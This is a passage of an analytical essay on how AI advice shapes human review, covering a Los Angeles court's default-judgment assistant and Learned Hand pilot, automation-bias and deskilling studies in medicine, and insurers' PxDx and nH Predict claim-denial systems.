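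The trial is therefore good evidence that the assistant speeds up careful review, but weak evidence that it would prevent the worst judgments in the audit. The researchers argue that the benefit could be larger in court, because the students working without the assistant had a checklist and more than twice as much time as the court's attorneys. That is plausible, but an attorney with four minutes also has less time to check the assistant's work. A single session also can't show what happens after months of nearly always correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, and said in the earlier version of their paper that it would come before any permanent deployment.

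The reference answers have weaknesses too. Three law students working as research assistants annotated each case, spending about 14 minutes each, and the team took the majority view. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.77 for the debtor's address but only 0.50 for the charge-off balance. On the date of last payment, the annotators disagreed with one another 12% of the time, and the assistant disagreed with their majority 13% of the time. Some of the assistant's apparent errors may therefore be annotator mistakes or points on which careful people differ. The annotators almost never chose "unclear", so they seldom noticed that a point was open to dispute.

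The annotators and the assistant also worked from the same list of questions, so the scores measure how well the assistant applied the reading of the statute that the Stanford team had agreed on with the court, not whether that reading is correct. The judges have begun to reconsider that reading for one requirement.

### A stricter reading of the hearsay rule

Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it but make an exception for business records. Central District Insider's *Credit Card Companies Beware* quotes the conditions in section 1271 of California's Evidence Code, which include a qualified witness explaining how the business prepared the record. This condition is difficult to meet for a debt buyer, whose employee may know nothing about how a bank kept its accounts years earlier.

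Section 1788.60, the statute on default judgments for debt buyers, requires "business records, authenticated through a sworn declaration" and doesn't mention section 1271. A debt buyer can argue that the omission was deliberate. The equivalent statute on private student loans, *Civil Code section 1788.206* (Public.Law), expressly requires records that would be admissible under section 1271, so legislators knew how to require them. According to a plaintiff's filing on the court-records site Trellis, legislators also deleted such wording from an earlier version of the debt-buyer bill. A debtor can reply that the ordinary rules of evidence apply unless a statute sets them aside, and that a California appellate court has enforced section 1271 strictly against records of credit card debt. Competent lawyers could accept either argument, so this rule is contested, although the rest of the checklist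 is mechanical.

According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay requirements, although it would make manual review more expensive. The paper doesn't specify the reading. It argues that courts are too short of staff to reconsider their own standards, and that an AI assistant would let them do so. A judge can hold that every declaration must explain how the original lender kept its records, but staff with four minutes to read 55 pages can't reliably enforce that reading unless software finds the relevant paragraph for them.

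The judges began considering the change before the court had adopted the assistant, so the software hasn't changed the law. But the episode suggests that the work involved in checking affects which readings a court is willing to adopt. This is a poor reason to prefer one reading, because the strength of the arguments about the wording of section 1788.60 doesn't depend on whether a check takes four minutes or forty. Still, a court that has been reading a statute leniently only because it lacked staff would have good reason to reconsider that reading.

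Software can also make an interpretation of a rule harder to change. The Stanford team built the assistant so that engineers can add or remove requirements separately, but it concedes that revising a rule will take more work and skill once the rule is in code, and calls this an open problem. A court could end up keeping the 2025 interpretation of the hearsay rule because nobody had budgeted for a new one. Debt buyers may also use up the time the assistant saves by using AI to file more suits.

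### The Learned Hand pilot

The court's other experiment gives AI a much larger role. In March 2026 the court announced a test of Learned Hand, software from the company of that name, and stressed that the tool would not replace judges' decision-making, according to the Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026). Six civil judges and their research attorneys can use it under a contract worth about $314,000 that runs into early 2027. The software combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It summarises motions, does legal research and can draft a tentative ruling, the provisional decision that a California judge often issues before a hearing so that lawyers know what to argue about.

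According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the software can imitate a judge's style using samples of her writing. Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, says the software also compares every sentence of a draft with the cited case law and gives the judge links to the sources. The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it.

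It isn't clear whether the software has contributed to a ruling that affects anybody. In *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a story by the news organisation CalMatters that LAist republished, the court's chief executive says the six judges and their attorneys use it mainly for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. But a court spokesperson says in the same story that testing involves only motions that judges have already decided, and that the court is months or years away from adopting such a tool. The contract permits tests on live cases, and the court wouldn't tell CalMatters whether litigants knew about them.

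Litigants may never learn that AI drafted a ruling, because the court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written the entire document. Judges must edit every draft they adopt, so a ruling that follows the court's procedure would seem not to require disclosure, even if the judge changed only a few words.

The court defends the arrangement by comparing the software with the people who already help judges. Its chief spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that research attorneys and law clerks have long summarised motions and drafted rulings, and that this "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role in decision-making". Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, accepts that AI could save judges time on repetitive work but objects to drafts that arrive before the judge has formed a view. One of the county's judges, who isn't in the pilot, made the same objection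 anonymously, saying that even a judge who rejects the draft may have taken it as her reference point, an effect known as anchoring.

Hochman's objection is hard to answer by comparing the software to human clerks, as the court does, because he applies it to clerks too. He says a clerk's recommendation "greatly influences" a judge who hasn't yet taken a position. The comparison therefore shows only that judges already accept some anchoring, not that the amount will stay the same. A clerk has limited time and her mistakes affect one judge, whereas the software can supply drafts to every judge in the county and may push them all in the same direction. A judge may also find it harder to read critically a draft that imitates her own style than a memo from a junior colleague. However, researchers can test software on thousands of motions before anyone relies on it, which nobody can do with a clerk.

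If the company has done such tests, it had not published the results by May 2026, though it told CalMatters that it checks for bias and accuracy. No results from the pilot seem to have appeared by early October either. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that Clio, a legal software company, has since bought Learned Hand.

The court says it evaluates the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to clerks, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These standards measure the quality of the draft, so they can't detect anchoring. If a polished draft persuades a judge to rule for the defendant when she would otherwise have ruled for the plaintiff, the court may well count the draft as a success. To find out how often this happens, the court would have to compare rulings by judges who saw a draft with rulings on the same motions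 by judges who didn't. It has announced nothing like Pakistan's trial of JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for judges.

This gap will matter more if the pilot expands. The contract allows the court to extend the tool to criminal motions to exclude evidence and to petitions from convicted people who want their cases reopened. Hochman calls this his greatest concern. The court's chief executive says the tool will stay in the civil division until the court's leaders are comfortable with it.

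### Checking a filing and editing a draft

Formally, people have the same authority over both systems. Nothing happens until an attorney or a judge acts, and she may disagree with the system whenever she likes. The systems differ in how much work it takes her to discover that she should disagree.

The Default Assistant gives an attorney one small answer with the sentence that supports it, whereas a draft ruling gives a judge pages of connected reasoning. She can use Learned Hand's links to confirm that a cited case exists and supports the sentence citing it. But to find an argument that the draft omits, she has to read the motions, which the draft was meant to save her from doing. A duty to edit doesn't solve this, since she can improve every sentence of a ruling without asking whether it should have come out the other way.

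*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* summarises earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. In one from 2024, 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of help. Highlighting the important passages cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In another, 59 law students who used GPT-4 for legal drafting worked much faster, but the quality of their work changed little. The models in these studies are old, and newer ones surely write better summaries and drafts, but better writing won't make omissions easier to spot.

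Drafting has one safeguard that default judgments lack. Civil motions usually have a lawyer on each side, and whoever loses the tentative ruling can challenge its reasoning at the hearing, which a debtor who never answered the lawsuit can't do. But the lawyer has to persuade the judge to abandon a position she has already published, and may not know that software helped write the ruling.

Courts can use the same software without asking it for a conclusion. Riverside County has given Learned Hand to seven attorneys, who mainly use it for research memos, and its chief executive told CalMatters that they don't use it for tentative rulings. A memo can still favour one side in what it includes, but the judge has to reach the result herself. Los Angeles could also let judges see a draft only after they have read the motions and noted a provisional view. This would protect their independence better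 than a duty to edit, but it would give up most of the time saving because judges would still have to read the motions. Klapper says that when he was a clerk, cases sat on his desk for nearly a year because he couldn't find five spare hours to do that reading.

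## Doctors who read cases with AI advice

Medicine provides the best measurements of how far professionals defer to machines, because later evidence often shows whether a doctor was right. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a breast scan was cancer, and a cancer that everyone missed usually turns up within a few years. Researchers can therefore deliberately give doctors wrong advice and count how many follow it. No later event shows whether a judge's ruling was right, so a judge who adopts a bad draft may never find out.

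### Which medical judgements involve interpretation

Grading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is partly a matter of interpretation, even though whether the woman has cancer is a question of fact. Radiologists use a scale called BI-RADS, in which each category comes with a recommendation. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another scan some months later, while category 4 means "suspicious" and usually leads to a biopsy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* notes that even trained radiologists read mammograms differently. The same image can therefore lead to a biopsy with one reader and reassurance with another.

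A biopsy doesn't settle that kind of disagreement. Suppose one radiologist chooses category 3, another chooses category 4, and the biopsy finds no cancer. The second radiologist may still have been right, because she claimed only that the risk was high enough to check. Over thousands of patients, researchers can test whether her category 4 scans contain about as many cancers as they should. But the right place to draw the line between the categories depends on how many needless biopsies are worth doing to find one cancer early.

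Other tasks involve less interpretation. A doctor who spots a growth in the bowel can remove it and send it to a laboratory. Diagnosing a patient from a written case falls in between, because the case has a known answer but experts must decide how much credit a partly right answer deserves.

### Experiments with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each shown with a category they believed a new AI product had suggested. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build the radiologists' confidence in the product, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

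| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers, who had practiced for more than 15 years on average according to the Radiological Society of North America, still misread more than half of the cases in which the AI advice was misleading.

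The inexperienced readers also made mistakes when the suggestion was right, giving a wrong grade in about a fifth of those cases. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave the right grade about a fifth of the time. Since 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, these rates imply an overall accuracy of about 62%, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion. The same calculation gives about 71% for the very experienced readers, so even with decades of expertise they did about as well as someone who copied every suggestion.

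*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the experiment measured reactions to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap between the columns may come from right suggestions improving the readers' grades.

In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19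 for very experienced readers.

Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune. But experts might resist a wrongly marked aneurysm better than a wrong BI-RADS category, because they can look at the marked vessel and recognise a shape they have seen before, whereas they cannot point to a single spot on a mammogram that puts it in category 3 instead of 4.

AI advice may also influence doctors' decisions about care more than their reading of images. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiologists in training graded breast images and chose what should happen to the patient next. Wrong AI estimates didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of their grades but did worsen their choices about treatment and follow-up, so a hospital that checked only the grades would have missed most of the harm. In 19.4%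 of the cases where the trainees had picked the right grade, they still changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. They paired a wrong grade with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

### Doctors trained to distrust the machine

Teaching doctors that AI makes mistakes might make them less likely to follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the model's original recommendations, which had no errors. The other half received recommendations that the researchers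 had altered to include errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with partly wrong advice.

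These averages cover all six cases. If the errors caused no loss on the three cases without them, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the model, so the loss was probably greater among doctors who read the wrong advice.

The trial shows that bad AI advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice. It can't show how much worse they are than diagnoses made without AI, because it had no group of doctors working without it. It also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have helped somewhat, but bad advice clearly still harmed the doctors' diagnoses. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but their users may also check them less.

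### Why good advice can fail to help

An experiment with planted errors mostly measures how often people follow bad advice, but doctors also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians and found that access to a language model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone did better than the physicians who used it.

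In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays, varying whether they saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The predictions were good, but they improved diagnoses on some X-rays and made them worse on others, so they didn't produce a reliable gain overall.

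The researchers traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came largely from the image they had just examined.

An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose one in five patients like this one has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. The software has analysed the same shadow and also reports 50%. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%. But the software used only information she had already taken into account, so its agreement should not raise her estimate above 50%.

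Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a scan either to the radiologist or to the machine, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the machine's prediction. This requires knowing in advance which of the two will do better on a particular scan. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes a method for finding out, and compares radiologists with eight leading models on 500 chest X-rays. The models are competitive with the radiologists overall. The method searches for groups of X-rays where a radiologist's reading still adds information that the models lack, and it needs X-rays with known answers to do so.

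Similar findings appear outside radiology. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created something tended to show gains. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. This makes sense if people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. The shortfall was slightly bigger in the team's 2026 analysis, so better models haven't removed the problem.

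Most of these experiments last a few hours. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's alarms at first and 12% by the second year.

The radiologists may have learned that the alarms were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. The researchers found no change in patient deaths, which is somewhat reassuring, but counting deaths would miss many unnecessary courses of treatment. Some radiologists rejected half of the alarms, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they were seeing very different patients, they can't all have been relying on the software appropriately.

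### Deciding how many radiologists read a scan

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a trial called MASAI, AI software gave each scan a risk score, and one radiologist read the low-scoring scans while two read the high-scoring ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They had randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within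 two years. These later diagnoses are an unusually good reference answer because they don't depend on the radiologists' or the software's opinion of the original scan.

HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it, or about 82 women compared with 93. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening wasn't appreciably worse than double reading, and it succeeded. The researchers acknowledge, in comments quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that the trial wasn't large enough to show that AI was better on this measure.

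In earlier results from the same trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false alarms and 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. The slightly lower number of interval cancers suggests that at least some of the extra detections mattered. The higher detection rate alone could not show this, because the extra tumours might never have caused trouble.

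MASAI used AI both to triage scans and to assist radiologists by marking them, so the trial can't show whether the gains came from the triage or the markings. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes these as separate possible roles for AI, along with a third, as an independent reader. The paper warns that triage may unconsciously change radiologists' judgment, because the scans they receive contain more cancers than usual. The trial also doesn't support giving every scan to one radiologist with AI. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, summarises the lesson as a possible role for "AI-enabled single reading", but the women with the highest risk scores still had two readers.

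This arrangement resembles one in which the AI decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a person, except that a radiologist still reads every clear case. If a patient with cancer gets a risk score that is too low, the patient loses a second opinion, which can matter, but the first radiologist may still find the cancer.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

If radiologists come to depend on AI markings, they may get worse at reading scans without them. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can draw a box around a suspected growth on the screen.

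Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 were highly experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

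*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted polyps (growths of any kind) at least 5 mm across instead of adenomas.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
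| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish detection rate with AI gives reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole decline. Randomised trials generally find that AI raises detection, but the Polish rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced. That difference wasn't statistically significant. Something else may have changed over the same months. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Endoscopists may have been hurrying, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

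The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But it was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

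The Norwegian study isn't decisive either. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. The studies also differed in that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear after AI is gone. An endoscopist used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less carefully on days without AI, then recover the habit of searching carefully once AI is gone for good.

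Evidence from Japan is consistent with the evidence from Norway. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline and the better endoscopists improved. However, the study took place at a single centre, and its authors included developers of the AI system.

Even a temporary effect would matter for research, because many trials compare the same doctors with AI switched on and off. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors less careful when it is off, such trials exaggerate how much it helps. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, largely avoided this problem by comparing whole facilities in the US health system for veterans. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities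 that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that didn't. AI therefore seems to help even compared with doctors who hadn't grown used to it. The researchers say its effect on skill remains undetermined.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter about the Polish study that doctors can lose practice at one task because they are paying more attention to another. They say this becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills that doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. A hospital that wants to make this comparison should start measuring doctors' performance before it installs the system.

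### Advice on questions that no test can settle

AI advice very probably influences experts on disputed rules too, because it influences them even when it is wrong. The effect may even be stronger there. The most experienced readers resisted advice that falsely reported an aneurysm but often accepted a false BI-RADS category, and residents kept the right category but changed what they did about it. Choosing a category and deciding what to do are the parts of this work that most resemble applying a disputed rule. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the effect is stronger for such rules, but it is plausible. Experts resist bad advice by noticing that it conflicts with the evidence, and when a rule has two defensible readings, advice in favour of either will fit much of the evidence.

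The methods for dealing with that pull carry over less well to courts. If a hospital's radiologists start rejecting fewer alarms, the hospital can check a sample of the scans against later tests to find out whether the alarms were right, but a court whose judges start changing fewer drafts has no equivalent test. The argument for giving each scan to either the doctor or the machine has the same problem, because it depends on knowing which of them is more accurate on which scans.

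An institution could still adapt the Swedish approach of using AI to decide how many people look at a case. Software trained on cases that several experts had decided independently might predict where experts are likely to disagree, and the institution could send those cases to two people and the rest to one. In mammography, the second reader is there mainly to catch cancers the first one missed. With a disputed rule, a second reader who disagreed would show that the rule could be interpreted another way, and someone with final authority would still have to choose between the interpretations.

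Medicine has questions of this kind too. Patients and insurers argue about whether a particular treatment is medically necessary, which a biopsy can't establish even when it shows that the patient has cancer.

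## Health insurers, algorithms and the meaning of medical necessity

American health insurers generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary". A patient's doctor recommends the treatment, but a doctor who works for the insurer, and has usually never met the patient, can refuse to cover it. Insurers now use software to pick out claims to refuse and to estimate how long a patient will need care. They say their doctors still make every decision to refuse a claim. Patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, allege that software makes the decisions and the doctors' review is a formality.

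### From a contract to a list of codes

Medical necessity is a legal standard, and its wording varies between contracts and statutes. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury. Many private contracts cover a treatment only if a prudent doctor would provide it under generally accepted standards of practice and no cheaper one would work equally well. Two doctors can agree on a patient's diagnosis and still disagree about whether a treatment is medically necessary.

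Insurers translate the standard into more specific coverage policies. Cigna's policy counts one kind of pelvic ultrasound as medically necessary for investigating suspected disease, or for monitoring a woman at increased risk of certain cancers, according to a complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Someone still has to judge how much suspicion or risk is enough. An insurer can remove that judgement by listing the diagnosis codes that justify each procedure code, so that software can do the checking. But the list is based on the coverage policy, which is separate from the insurance plan the patient bought. As the court pointed out, Cigna's coverage policy doesn't necessarily mirror the plan's terms.

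A dispute over a $350 blood test shows how readings of medical necessity can differ. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no documented deficiency. That reasoning treats the test as a way to monitor a known deficiency, but van Terheyden's doctor had ordered it to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer eventually sided with the patient, and Cigna paid.

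The reviewer noted that the test did find a deficiency. But as with a biopsy after a mammogram, the result doesn't settle whether the doctor was right to order the test.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's system for comparing codes is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Alan Muney, later the company's chief medical officer, helped develop it more than a decade ago. The news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described it in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

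1. After treating a patient, a doctor or hospital sends Cigna a claim with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software checks the pair of codes against Cigna's list. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically.
3. If they don't match, the software sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors as a proposed denial.
4. The director signs the denial electronically. Former employees say that directors signed them in batches.
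5. Cigna sends the patient a letter explaining the denial and how to appeal.

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents. One director denied 121,000, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

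The two sides disagree about what the directors could see. Former employees told ProPublica that directors saw no patient records, and two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic facts about the patient. Cigna says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed with the court, that directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another. Even on Cigna's account, directors apparently didn't have the treating doctor's notes explaining why the patient needed the test.

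In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Whether or not PxDx is an algorithm, the patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would make these determinations, and the patients say that nobody with medical training did. Cigna replied that the patients' own complaint describes doctors using the system.

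The judge rejected Cigna's reply in March 2025. He held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision can't be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", even assuming that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential standard for interpreting its own plans. The director was a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because no denial could go out without a signature, but under this ruling signing a denial isn't enough to count as deciding it.

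At this stage of the case, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he decided what the plans mean but not what Cigna did. He also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified any plan terms that entitled them to the treatments. If they win, they will have established that Cigna owed them a doctor's review, but not that they needed the care.

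Three of the six original plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx after Cigna produced evidence that it had denied their bills by other means. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until October 29 to apply to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. The trial is currently scheduled for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

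PxDx also changed which rules were worth enforcing. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. Cigna estimated that the change would let it refuse 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna would therefore have lost money enforcing the restriction by hand, much as the Los Angeles court couldn't afford to enforce a stricter reading of the hearsay rule.

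### What successful appeals reveal about other denials

Patients who appeal often win, and critics cite this as evidence that most denials are wrong. In a letter to Cigna reported by ProPublica, members of Congress cited a reversal rate of about 80% for certain denials of prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment). They suggested that if PxDx had a similar record, policyholders were probably paying for care that Cigna should have covered. In their complaint against UnitedHealth, patients allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal PxDx denials.

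Take an invented insurer that denies 10,000 claims. Patients appeal 500 of the denials (5%) and win 400 of those appeals (80%). Assume for now that every appeal reaches the right result. If u is the share of the other 9,500 denials that were wrong, then

overall error rate = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95u = 0.04 + 0.95u.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong (u) | Wrong denials out of 10,000 | Overall error rate |
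|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 4% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 5,150 | 51.5% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 80% |

The same 80% reversal rate is compatible with every row. As with challenges in baseball, the people who contest a decision are not a random sample. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests that u is below 80%. It is hard to guess how far below, because some people with strong cases also give up, especially when the bill is small. Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that insurers know when patients "will grumble but still write a check".

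A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. Cigna says its directors overturn denials when they receive new information showing that a test was necessary. In that case, the denial may have been correct based on the codes, even though the patient needed the test. In other cases, the second doctor may have read the standard more generously than the first.

An insurer could measure u by giving the full medical records from a random sample of unappealed denials to doctors who don't know the outcome. About 400 cases would be enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points. If two doctors reviewed each case separately, their disagreements would also show how many denials depended on a disputed reading.

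### nH Predict and the end of a nursing stay

A PxDx denial leaves a patient with a bill for care she has already had. Skilled nursing facilities take people who need daily nursing or rehabilitation, often after a hospital stay. When an insurer stops paying for a patient's stay, she may have to leave while she still needs help. The dispute over nH Predict concerns Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide Medicare benefits.

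The software estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing her with earlier patients. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays and that UnitedHealth acquired in 2020. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the software as a tool that helps patients and staff plan ahead. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The directors are physicians, and they make any denial after looking at the patient's clinical information.

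Medicare's test for these stays is whether the patient needs daily skilled care that "as a practical matter" only a skilled nursing facility can provide. Suppose the software predicts a 17-day stay for a woman recovering from a broken hip. By day 17 she can walk with a frame, but she lives alone at the top of a flight of stairs. The facility's doctor thinks she still needs to be there, but the insurer's doctor thinks a therapist could visit her at home.

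They disagree about what counts as practical, and the prediction can't resolve that. It is also an imperfect measure of medical need, because how long earlier patients stayed depended partly on when their insurers stopped paying.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of its physicians, and that naviHealth disciplined employees who departed from the software's predictions. UnitedHealth says the software doesn't make coverage decisions. Neither account rules out a less direct influence. If coordinators start questioning a stay on day 17 because the software gave that date, the patient is already being treated as due to leave when the case reaches the physician. Earlier experiments found that doctors sometimes change a patient's treatment to fit a wrong AI estimate, so a physician could review every case and still be swayed by the prediction.

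The best-known figure in the case comes from a 2024 Senate investigation. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the investigation confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays "more than doubled" after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much of it the software caused, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time. A higher denial rate also doesn't by itself show that the additional denials were wrong.

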